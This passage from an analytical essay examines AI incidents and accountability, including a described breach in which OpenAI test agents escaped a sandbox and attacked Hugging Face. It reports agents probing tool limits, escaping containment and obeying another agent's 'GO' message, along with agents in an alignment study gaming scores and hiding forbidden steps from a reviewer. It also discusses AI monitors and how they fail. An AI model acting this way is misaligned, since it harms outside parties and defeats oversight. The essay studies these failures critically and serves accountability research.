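| Nobody | 20 × 25 | 500 |
| Attackers only | 20 × 29 + 40 × 30 | 1,780 |
| Both sides | 60 × 20 | 1,200 |
| Both sides, with installation in 5 days | 60 × 5 | 300 |
| Both sides, but defenders get it 30 days earlier and miss 10 flaws | 10 × 21 | 210 |

If attackers will have the new model anyway, defenders should have it too, because that lowers exposure from 1,780 to 1,200. But exposure was only 500 when nobody had the model. The defensive argument is therefore a good reason to share a model that attackers already have, but it is a reason to create one only if somebody else is about to do so. Tan's model of the race relies on the same assumption about rivals.

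Installation is the slowest step in the example. The defenders are no worse off with the new model than before only if they can install a patch in about eight days. Brockman's tenfold advantage in computing power would help them find more flaws, but it would do little for a hospital that can restart its systems only once a month.

A head start helps even more. Defenders who get the model 30 days early can patch the 50 flaws they find before attackers know about them. This is a reason to release a model to selected defenders first. An open-weight release gives it to both sides on the same day, although it also reaches defenders whom no company would have selected. Hugging Face, for example, was outside OpenAI's programme until after the breach. The time for a head start may also be short. Perrigo reported that open models were widely seen as three to six months behind the best closed ones.

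The example leaves out one factor that favors attackers and one that favors defenders. Attackers may need only one usable route, while defenders have to close them all. This may be why Amodei fears that attackers have a structural advantage. But software has a limited number of flaws, so defenders who get through the first rounds will end up with safer software, as long as patches and new code don't keep adding flaws.

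The example also concerns finding flaws, which helps both attackers and defenders. Hugging Face instead used AI to understand an attack that had already happened, which is much less useful to attackers. Allowing more of this work would be easier to justify than the general loosening of guardrails Sacks wanted, though a model that explains attack code to an investigator can also explain it to an inexperienced attacker.

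### A better model would not have made the mistake

In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said he was confident that his company's cars would have handled the situation. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, reported that his company had run its driver-assistance software on the police video of the crash and that the software detected the pedestrian about one second before impact.

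Such claims hold only if the failure came from something the system could not do, a better system could do it, and the better system would not fail in some other way. Krafcik and Shashua may have been right about the first two. But a car at 40 miles an hour travels about 18 metres in a second and needs more distance than that to stop, so Mobileye's warning would probably have made the crash less severe without preventing it. And a test on one crash, after everyone knew where to look, is weak evidence of how often a system fails. The companies would have had to compare crashes over many miles to measure that.

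Federal investigators later found that Uber's system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Competitors had drawn attention to the superior technology they were developing, and better software could have helped. So could a simpler safeguard already in the car, Volvo's emergency brakes, which Uber had disabled whenever its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations for the investigators, those brakes avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

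The Hugging Face breach was similar in this respect, since OpenAI had monitoring but did not switch it on for the test. The agents' failure is also hard to attribute to a lack of ability. OpenAI found that its models cheated on tasks in more complex ways as they became more capable. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the breach, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. A less capable model with the same habits would not have escaped the sandbox.

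The agents lacked a disposition to stop. OpenAI therefore plans to reward models for recognising that a task is broken, and to train them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. One agent in the breach had paused to consider whether it was allowed to attack Hugging Face, then continued because another agent had written "GO" on the message board. This training could make a model behave better without making it more capable, but developers usually deliver both improvements in the same release, which makes them hard to separate in practice. Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure in OpenAI's repeat of the test, but it was also much better than its predecessor at cyberattacks. If the training fails in a situation the test did not cover, the failure will occur in a more capable model.

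Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers often see the human operator as the unreliable part of a system and try to automate the operator's work. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave operators with the tasks they don't know how to automate. Operators usually end up watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

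People are bad at monitoring automated systems, which was the job of the person in Uber's test car. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators who rarely control a process by hand also lose the skill they need when they have to take over in an emergency. Bainbridge also saw that no person can check a computer's decisions as they happen if it makes them faster than a person can and takes more factors into account. A better system therefore makes human intervention rarer and harder and gives the designers' errors more influence, rather than simply removing human error.

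### Only AI can check AI at this scale

If people cannot monitor a fast and complicated AI, the obvious alternative is to have another AI do it. This argument assumes that there is too much for people to check, that the checking AI does not share the faults of the AI it checks, and that somebody acts on what it finds.

The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence for the first assumption. Wijk and colleagues could investigate it only by having GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts. OpenAI wants monitoring that works as fast as the agents do, and eventually systems that shut down a dangerous run without waiting for a person.

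There is less evidence that the monitors are reliable. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the agents in time, but that estimate comes from a test on a known event. OpenAI also writes that it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor better at spotting this type of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, the estimate is too favourable. The response to alarms was also a weakness, since OpenAI's staff had let an earlier run continue after an alarm in June.

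Companies also want AI to do research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) points out that AI models already help develop their successors, and asks whether they can also help alignment research keep up. A study from August 2026 gives the best evidence so far that AI models can do some of this research.

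In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Kirchner works at Anthropic, Chen did the work on a fellowship there, and Wen is at the University of California, Berkeley. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and trained the target model for about half an hour. It could then see its score and the other agents' results before trying again.

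The score came from three to five existing tests of the behaviour. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 per cent of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across the tests, which is zero if any of them is zero, so they could not do well by improving on two tests and ignoring a third. They never saw the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

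The agents found methods that worked on all ten behaviours. According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. They improved results on a test hidden from the agents and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost every case they reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

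Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid the participants $150 an hour. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved safety and left the model's general abilities intact.

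The setup of the comparison favours the agents. People had up to eight hours to write down an idea but could not see the result and revise it. The winning automated method was the best of about 150, so some of its lead is luck. On deception, Anthropic compares the 85 per cent of the gap that the agents closed with an average of 20 per cent for six human proposals, but it also reports that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues think people could choose the tests and refine the methods that the agents find, and they do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

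In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it found a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This result is relevant to whether today's models could align stronger ones. But the experiment covered only the same ten behaviours, and a model could do well on all ten and still be unsafe in other ways.

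A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts (2.4 per cent), and the researchers excluded them. Agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, built training data to imitate the tests, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The monitor and the agents were all Opus 4.8, so the 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the model detected in copies of itself. Anthropic thinks it found most of the cheating because this model still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

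The study shows that AI can search for a fix quickly when people have already built good tests for the fault. No such test existed for the message boards that OpenAI's agents set up, and Anthropic lists among the study's limits failures that are too rare or too new to have a test. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the stage of training in which OpenAI saw its agents' cheating increase. The title quoted above limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Another version of the paper has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It says that an objective test, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works, but people chose the tests.

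### Remedies after other scares

In 2009 Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles discovered that over 18 months it had given 206 patients about eight times the intended dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had changed the settings on a working scanner, and nobody had noticed the effect on the dose. Newspapers then reported overdoses at other hospitals.

*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, examines what manufacturers did next. It compares patents for radiation imaging devices with patents for other medical technologies, before and after the publicity. Patents for ways to reduce or control the dose increased, and companies brought more new devices to market. The industry agreed on a standard for scanners that warn the operator when a dose exceeds a set level. Patents measure invention, so the study cannot show how many overdoses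 the new technology prevented. But it is good evidence that a publicised failure can direct innovation towards safety.

Manufacturers developed the safer scanners in response to a particular hazard. They did not claim that a more powerful scanner would solve the problem. Hospitals could compare the doses of different machines before buying one, but a customer choosing an AI agent has no comparable number for the risk that it will break into another company.

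The United States responded on a much larger scale to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The government spent heavily on research into dangerous germs and treatments for the diseases they cause. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest level of biological containment rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. It also found that no federal agency was responsible for assessing the combined risk of these laboratories.

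The FBI eventually concluded that a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland had sent the letters, and suggested that he had wanted to revive support for his struggling vaccine research. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel found in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the attack began inside a programme meant to defend against such attacks, and the government's response gave many more people access to dangerous germs.

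The expansion may have been justified. Vaccines and drugs also protect against attacks from abroad and natural outbreaks, and the government began building laboratories years before the FBI named its suspect. But the government kept treating more research as the answer without knowing whether research had been the source of the attack it was responding to. OpenAI's agents likewise escaped from a test that was part of the company's safety work. Running more tests of dangerous capabilities on stronger models would create more chances for an escape unless containment also improved.

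### When a technological fix works

In *Three rules for technological fixes* (2008), science policy researchers Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three conditions for predicting whether technology will solve a social problem. First, the technology should contain most of the link between cause and effect, so that its results depend little on who uses it. Second, people should be able to agree on whether it has worked. Third, research should build on an existing standard technical core. Vaccines meet all three conditions, but methods of teaching children to read do not, because the results depend on teachers, schools and families, and experts disagree about how to measure them.

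The dose warning on a scanner meets the conditions fairly well. The machine measures the dose itself, everyone can agree whether it was too high, and engineers already understood how to control it. The new biodefence laboratories meet the conditions less well, especially the second. A year without an anthrax attack might mean that the research had deterred attackers, or that nobody had planned one.

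Of the AI remedies, a patch for a known flaw is the most like a vaccine. Once a company installs the patch, attacks that rely on the flaw fail no matter who attempts them, and a tester can confirm this. A more capable model is less like a vaccine because its effect on security depends on who gets it first and how quickly companies install the patches. The automated alignment study meets the second condition, but only for faults that have tests whose results anyone can check. The third condition is the hardest to meet for AI agents because no developer yet has a standard method for keeping a persistent agent within its task for days at a time.

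These conditions favour narrow remedies: installing patches faster, switching on the monitor, and letting a verified investigator submit attack code. Each could have helped at Hugging Face with the technology available at the time.

### What would count against the argument

An incident doesn't support the case for more capable AI if people would have made the same case after the opposite outcome. When an attack succeeds, they can argue that defenders need better AI, and when defenders use AI to stop it, they can argue that AI works and defenders should have more of it. Similarly, they can respond to a model's misbehavior by saying the next model will behave better, and to its good behavior by saying the developer can safely build a stronger one. Supporters of a pause can make the same mistake by treating each incident as proof of danger and each quiet month as luck.

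Anyone who makes one of these arguments can avoid the problem by naming in advance a result that would change their mind. The defensive argument would be much weaker if new models found flaws much faster than companies could repair them and the number of serious intrusions rose after each release. A company could publish the time from finding a flaw to installing the patch, which would show whether the company was closer to the 1,200 flaw-days in the example or the 300.

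A developer that promises a better model could report how often the old and new models leave their assigned task in situations chosen by outsiders. The promise would look weak if the new model avoided the old failure but introduced more harmful ones. To test an AI monitor that checks other AI systems, outsiders could plant known violations among ordinary transcripts and count how many the monitor missed. It would be a bad sign if a monitor mostly missed violations by copies of itself.

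Some of the necessary data may come from the companies that argue for more open AI. A working group of Nvidia's alliance is drafting guidelines for collecting confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses and publishing what they have in common, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. If the reports record which safeguards were switched off and which known flaws were unpatched, they could show how many incidents companies could have prevented with tools they already had.

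## How responsibility spreads across many actors

If investigators find that a company already had a tool that would have prevented an incident, they have to work out whose job it was to use it. Many people and companies contribute to a typical AI failure, and each can blame the others. Sometimes nobody could have predicted what the AI did, and sometimes the public blames a person who had little control over the AI. These problems have different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

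### Many hands

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), writing about governments in which many officials shape each decision. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) extends the argument to disasters such as oil spills and bank failures.

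We may punish people who could not have prevented the disaster if we blame only individuals, but blaming only the organisation makes its members either all guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson thinks we can usually assign more responsibility to individuals than people suppose. He considers a person responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

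Thompson rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," because if it excuses one person, it also excuses the substitute, and so on until nobody is responsible. AI developers use a version of this excuse when they argue that a rival would build a dangerous model anyway. In Tan's model of the race, that belief can make it rational for a company to deploy first. On Thompson's view, the company would still be responsible for the result.

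Even when every individual fault has been identified, the faults may seem minor compared with the harm. An engineer who forgets to switch on a monitor makes an ordinary mistake, even if the result is a break-in at another company. Thompson wants organisations to appoint specific people to look for weaknesses in how the organisation works, and to fix them or recommend fixes. If the same weakness causes another disaster, everyone will know who should have dealt with it. He admits that this means "creating more hands", though with clearer duties. The overseers must be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best usually work for it. The outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside AI companies would face the same difficulty.

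Many hands is one of four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996 and that Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) apply to machine learning. The others are treating software errors as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. Fortune came close to blaming the computer when it called the Hugging Face breach a "rogue AI attack" in a headline, even though people had decided to run the agents without the usual monitoring.

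### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and nobody could foresee or control its behaviour well enough to be fairly blamed. This can happen even if only one person built and used the machine. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, ties responsibility for ordinary machines to control. The operator is responsible for the consequences of using a machine that works as its maker specified, while the maker is responsible if the machine has a fault.

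A machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the company loses money. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and its maker could not have predicted it. The lift learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are part of its normal operation. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame the maker for this particular mistake. He thinks society is unlikely to give up such machines, so it needs another way to deal with the harm they cause.

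The usual reply is that the maker chose to release a machine it could not predict. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Thompson's account supports a stronger reply, that to be responsible an executive needs to have foreseen only that mistakes of that kind were likely, not the exact mistake. OpenAI could not have known that its agents would attack Hugging Face, but one of its teams had noticed agents getting online as early as May.

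Matthias also argues that there may be no safer alternative. This is plausible for one of his other examples, a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no specialist. The argument is less convincing for OpenAI's test, which the company could have run with its existing monitoring switched on.

A developer might take every reasonable precaution and still cause harm. Blaming it would be unfair, but strict liability requires a manufacturer to compensate victims without proof that it was careless. One traditional argument for this rule is that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. The European Union's version covers AI products released from 9 December 2026, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

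### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to the person closest to an automated system, who takes much of the blame for a failure of the whole system despite having had little control over it.

During the Three Mile Island accident, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing it mainly to human error.

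Elish found a similar pattern in the case of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the designers and managers had put them in a position where such mistakes were likely. She also points out that American aviation rules make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the computer does.

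Experiments support part of her argument. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* reports that people blame a human more if that person could in theory have taken control from an AI, even if there was no time to do so. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers confirm each automatic lane change by clicking a turn signal. Some AI agents similarly ask a user to approve their commands. A user who has to approve hundreds of commands cannot examine each one properly, but may seem responsible for all of them.

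Not every accident has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Few people blamed the technicians. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. She bases this on a handful of cases, and the technicians, unlike the pilots, also had almost no way to see that anything was wrong.

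At Hugging Face, nobody was steering the agents. The closest people were perhaps the OpenAI staff who had advised in June that an earlier run need not stop, but the attorneys general and Schneier criticised the company instead. When an agent has no supervisor, there may be nobody close enough to it to take the blame in place of its developer. A developer that adds a supervisor with little real control may create a moral crumple zone without making the agent much safer.

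### What shared liability does to a precaution

Suppose a safety measure costs $2 million and reduces expected harm (the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability) by $10 million. A company that bears the whole loss gains $8 million by taking the measure. If ten companies each bear a tenth of the loss, a company that takes the measure alone spends $2 million to save itself $1 million. None of them has a financial reason to act alone, although the group would gain $8 million if one did.

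The ten companies could pay $200,000 each, but every company would prefer the other nine to pay. Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If the members of a team divide everything they produce among themselves, no division gives each member the full incentive to make an effort. An outsider can solve the problem by penalising the whole team when it falls short, because the penalties can then add up to more than the loss.

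Liability rules also affect how much each party may have to pay. Under several liability, a party pays only for its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all the compensation due from any party that was partly at fault. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1 per cent at fault, a rich defendant 1 per cent and a poor defendant 98 per cent. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant, who can usually try to recover most of it from the poor one.

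In the example with ten companies, joint and several liability makes no difference if they can all pay and settle up fairly afterwards. If only two can pay, each of them bears $5 million of the expected loss and has good reason to take the measure. If five can pay, each breaks even by taking it. The rule therefore works mainly by shifting the shares of parties that cannot pay onto parties that can, even those that did little to cause the harm.

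Under a negligence standard, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A measure that costs $2 million and prevents $10 million of harm is clearly reasonable. If the court decides that the measure was one company's job, that company faces the whole $10 million loss. If the court finds all ten companies equally careless, each faces $1 million, which is less than the measure costs.

| Rule | Saved by the company that takes the measure | Gain after paying $2 million |
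|---|---|---|
| One company bears the whole loss | $10 million | $8 million |
| Several liability, ten equal shares | $1 million | −$1 million |
| Joint and several liability, all ten can pay | $1 million | −$1 million |
| Joint and several liability, only two can pay | $5 million | $3 million |
| Negligence, the measure was one company's job | $10 million | $8 million |
| Negligence, all ten equally careless | $1 million | −$1 million |

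Negligence works better if each company has a precaution of its own. Suppose ten companies can each spend $2 million on a measure that reduces expected harm by $10 million. If none of them does, the expected harm is $100 million, and each company's share is $10 million. If the companies share losses regardless of fault, the first to take its measure spends $2 million to reduce its share by only $1 million, so it loses money by acting. Under a negligence standard, it avoids its whole $10 million share because it owes nothing for the harm the others fail to prevent.

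All this assumes that courts can find out what happened. If a company is responsible for the whole loss but expects only a 15 per cent chance of paying it, the measure saves it an expected $1.5 million, which is less than the measure costs. The measure is worth taking only if the company expects that chance to be at least 20 per cent. Missing records, or an AI whose behaviour nobody can explain, could therefore weaken even a clear rule.

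### When others could act

People may also do less because they expect someone else to act, even if nobody is weighing the pros and cons. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students talked over an intercom, and one participant appeared to have a seizure. Most students who thought they were the only listener went for help before the seizure ended, while most who thought four others were listening did not.

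Later research was more encouraging. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Peter Fischer and colleagues found that the bystander effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of public conflicts and found that someone usually intervened, and that intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present.

A victim can be more likely to get help from a group even when each person in it is less likely to help. Suppose a person alone helps 80 per cent of the time, while each of five people helps independently 30 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the five helps is about 83 per cent. This is reassuring only if any one person can prevent the harm. If five companies control five different safeguards and all are necessary, one company's neglect is enough to cause a failure. Unlike strangers, companies also have contracts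 and assigned duties.

There is some evidence that an artificial partner can have a similar effect. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, people who worked with a virtual partner reported less control over the outcome than people who worked alone. But the time between their action and its result seemed shorter to them, which psychologists treat as a sign of a stronger sense of control. It is unclear which measure would better predict how carefully someone supervises an AI.

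### Whom people blame when an AI acts on its own

A company might escape some blame if its AI appears to have made its own decision. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people assign blame, using stories about an AI that hacks bank accounts. Participants from Britain and the United States rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, so they could blame every party heavily.

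When the user ordered the hacking, the average blame was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user only told the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well hardly changed these numbers.

Another experiment, with 159 participants, added the company that developed the AI to the stories. In the story where the user ordered the hacking, the developer had discovered in tests that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the story where the AI chose to hack, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in the two stories. Adding the developer reduced the blame on the user but had little effect on the blame on the AI.

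This suggests that an AI's autonomy reduces blame for users more than for developers. But the developer's wrongdoing also differed between the two stories. In one, the developer skipped tests, and in the other, the developer ignored their results. If people consider skipping tests worse, that difference could have hidden a reduction in the developer's blame due to the AI's autonomy.

In studies of self-driving vehicles and robot soldiers, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that people blamed manufacturers and technology executives more as the human user became less involved. *Who's to Blame?* by Meier, Wylie and Laham reports three studies with 628 participants, which found that breaking a norm increased blame by a similar amount for humans and machines.

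Other results are less favourable to accountability. Carro and Lagnado cite an earlier study in which people who saw a mind in an AI blamed the AI more and held the humans less accountable. Nguyen and colleagues review another experiment, in which stories based on publicised AI failures led people to see more wrong in the AI's actions, but not in those of the organisation or its programmers.

A court cannot make an AI pay, so Nguyen and colleagues examined how people reassign its share of the blame. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases. In one, an AI deleted important business data, and in another, criminals used AI to imitate a voice and fake a kidnapping. Participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that had deployed it. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide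 the fault again without it.

Of the 190 participants who passed the checks in both cases, 36 per cent blamed the AI in at least one. They did so more often in the two cases where the company had contributed to the harm. When the AI was removed, some of its share of the blame went to the user or the victim in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed it. This is partly arithmetic, because removing the AI raises everyone else's percentage if their relative shares stay the same. In 26 of the 95 answers where this could be calculated, the victim or user received more blame than they would have if the relative shares had stayed the same.

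One participant first assigned 10 per cent of the responsibility to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. With the AI excluded, the victim's share rose to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, while the company's fell to 30. If a court deducted the victim's share from a $100,000 loss, the victim would receive $75,000, compared with $90,000 if the AI's original share had been added to the company's. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault receives nothing.

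The study had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may just reflect people answering slightly differently the second time. Its results are still compatible with those of Carro and Lagnado, whose participants could blame an AI without blaming the company any less. Jurors have to divide a fixed total of blame, so a company can pay less when an AI is also on the list, even if nobody thinks the company behaved any better.

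Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that a victim could collect the full compensation from any one of them. This would protect the victim if the AI's user had no money. But if jurors shifted some of the AI's blame onto the victim, the victim would still lose that share of the compensation.

### The AI supply chain

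A developer trains an AI model, an evaluation contractor tests it, a cloud host supplies the computers, a deployer builds an agent with it, and a user gives the agent instructions. If the agent deletes another company's records, all five may have truthful defenses. The developer can say that the deployer gave the agent too much access, and the deployer can say that it relied on the developer's safety claims. The contractor can say that it tested only what it was asked to test, the cloud host can say that it did not inspect its customers' work, and the user can say that they only wanted to free some storage.

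Many of the AI engineers David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023) similarly did not think it was their responsibility, or within their power, to address the harms a finished system might cause. Engineers build AI from modules, separate pieces of software that others combine and adapt. This attitude can be reasonable for each engineer, since the maker of a module may not know how others will use it, but it can leave nobody examining the whole product.

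The experiments suggest that dividing an AI into components may also affect public blame. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI that chose to hack as a language model and a separate tool that carried out its plans, participants gave the user an average blame rating of 28, compared with 50 in the earlier experiment with a single AI. The comparison is not exact because the two experiments had different participants. But the user's actions were the same in both, and participants could blame one party more without blaming another less.

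A supply chain does not have to weaken responsibility. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers and deployers can decide by contract who pays for a failure. In the example with ten companies, a contract that made one company pay the whole loss would give that company a reason to take the $2 million measure. But a stronger company may use the contract to push the risk onto a weaker one that cannot fix the problem. Outsiders such as Hugging Face have no say in these contracts.

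In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI itself trained the models, ran the test and managed the network from which the agents escaped. The break-ins by Anthropic's models, by contrast, happened in tests run by third parties, so both the developer and the evaluator could have checked whether the model had internet access. A thorough check by either might have prevented the break-ins, but each had some reason to expect the other to do it.

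### One name to blame

A highly visible incident gives each party more reason to blame others, because admitting fault can bring lawsuits and drive customers away. The publicity can even discourage independent investigators from naming anyone. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Thompson quotes one of its chairs, who later explained that newspapers would have written about nothing else if the report had criticised a senior official by name.

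The public tends to blame a single actor. This can improve the incentives of a company that expects to be blamed, because customers' distrust need not be divided equally among everyone involved. In the earlier example, a company with a tenth of the liability would take the $2 million measure if it also expected the measure to prevent more than $1 million in lost business. But public blame gives a little-known evaluation contractor no additional reason to act. If the public blames a user who could not have prevented the failure, the pressure on the companies that could have prevented it may even fall.

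Publicity can also make a company reluctant to disclose its part in an incident. The Hugging Face breach was linked to OpenAI only when OpenAI came forward. A company with a smaller part in a similar failure might stay silent while the public blames someone else. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, perhaps partly because it is easier to admit to an incident when another company has already admitted to a worse one.

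## Who has been held responsible after an incident

Courts, prosecutors and accident investigators can disagree with the public about who was at fault. They can demand documents and question witnesses, and they may take years to decide. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged only the person behind the wheel. Three companies blamed one another for an oil rig explosion in 2010, and a judge eventually assigned each a percentage of the fault.

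### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit in the driver's seat and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, determined in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone was distracting her. She looked up about a second before the impact.

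The board listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. The company had not properly assessed the risks or supervised its operators, and had done too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors were weak oversight by Arizona's transport department and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired.

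It is hard to see why the board called the operator's lapse the cause and Uber's failings only contributing factors. The board described long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber should have expected some operators to behave as Vasquez did. Some months before the collision, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, also finds the board's conclusion surprising. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" at Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

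The board does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors said in March 2019, eight months before the board's report came out, that Uber was not criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family shortly after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. No court therefore decided how much the company had contributed to her death.

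Vasquez was in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but she was not blameless. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and for about nine months the company did not let its cars drive themselves on any public road. It also made Volvo's emergency brakes available while its own system was driving. So a company can change after an accident without being convicted, but a settlement or a voluntary repair does not oblige its rivals to change.

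### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, and oil leaked from the well for 87 days. BP was in charge of the well. Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew, and Halliburton had pumped in the cement that should have sealed the well.

Three weeks later, senior managers of the three companies testified in the Senate. The table compares their arguments with the share of fault that a federal judge later assigned to each.

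| Company | Its argument in May 2010 | Share of the fault in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| BP | Transocean's blowout preventer, a device meant to shut off the well, had failed | 67% |
| Transocean | The operator, BP, was responsible for the well from beginning to end, and the cement or the steel casing must have failed | 30% |
| Halliburton | It had followed BP's instructions | 3% |

President Obama called the hearings a "ridiculous spectacle", but each company's argument had some truth in it. The blowout preventer failed, BP made the main decisions about the well, and Halliburton was working for BP. If correctly pointing out another company's role were an excuse, all three companies would have escaped responsibility.

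BP began paying long before anyone had settled these arguments. The Oil Pollution Act, passed after the Exxon Valdez spill, requires a "responsible party" to pay for the cleanup and other people's losses even if it did nothing wrong. For an offshore well, this is normally the company that holds the lease. Fishermen and hotel owners therefore did not have to prove which company had made which mistake. The law capped payments for losses like theirs at $75 million, but BP, under pressure from the White House, waived the cap and agreed to put $20 billion into a fund.

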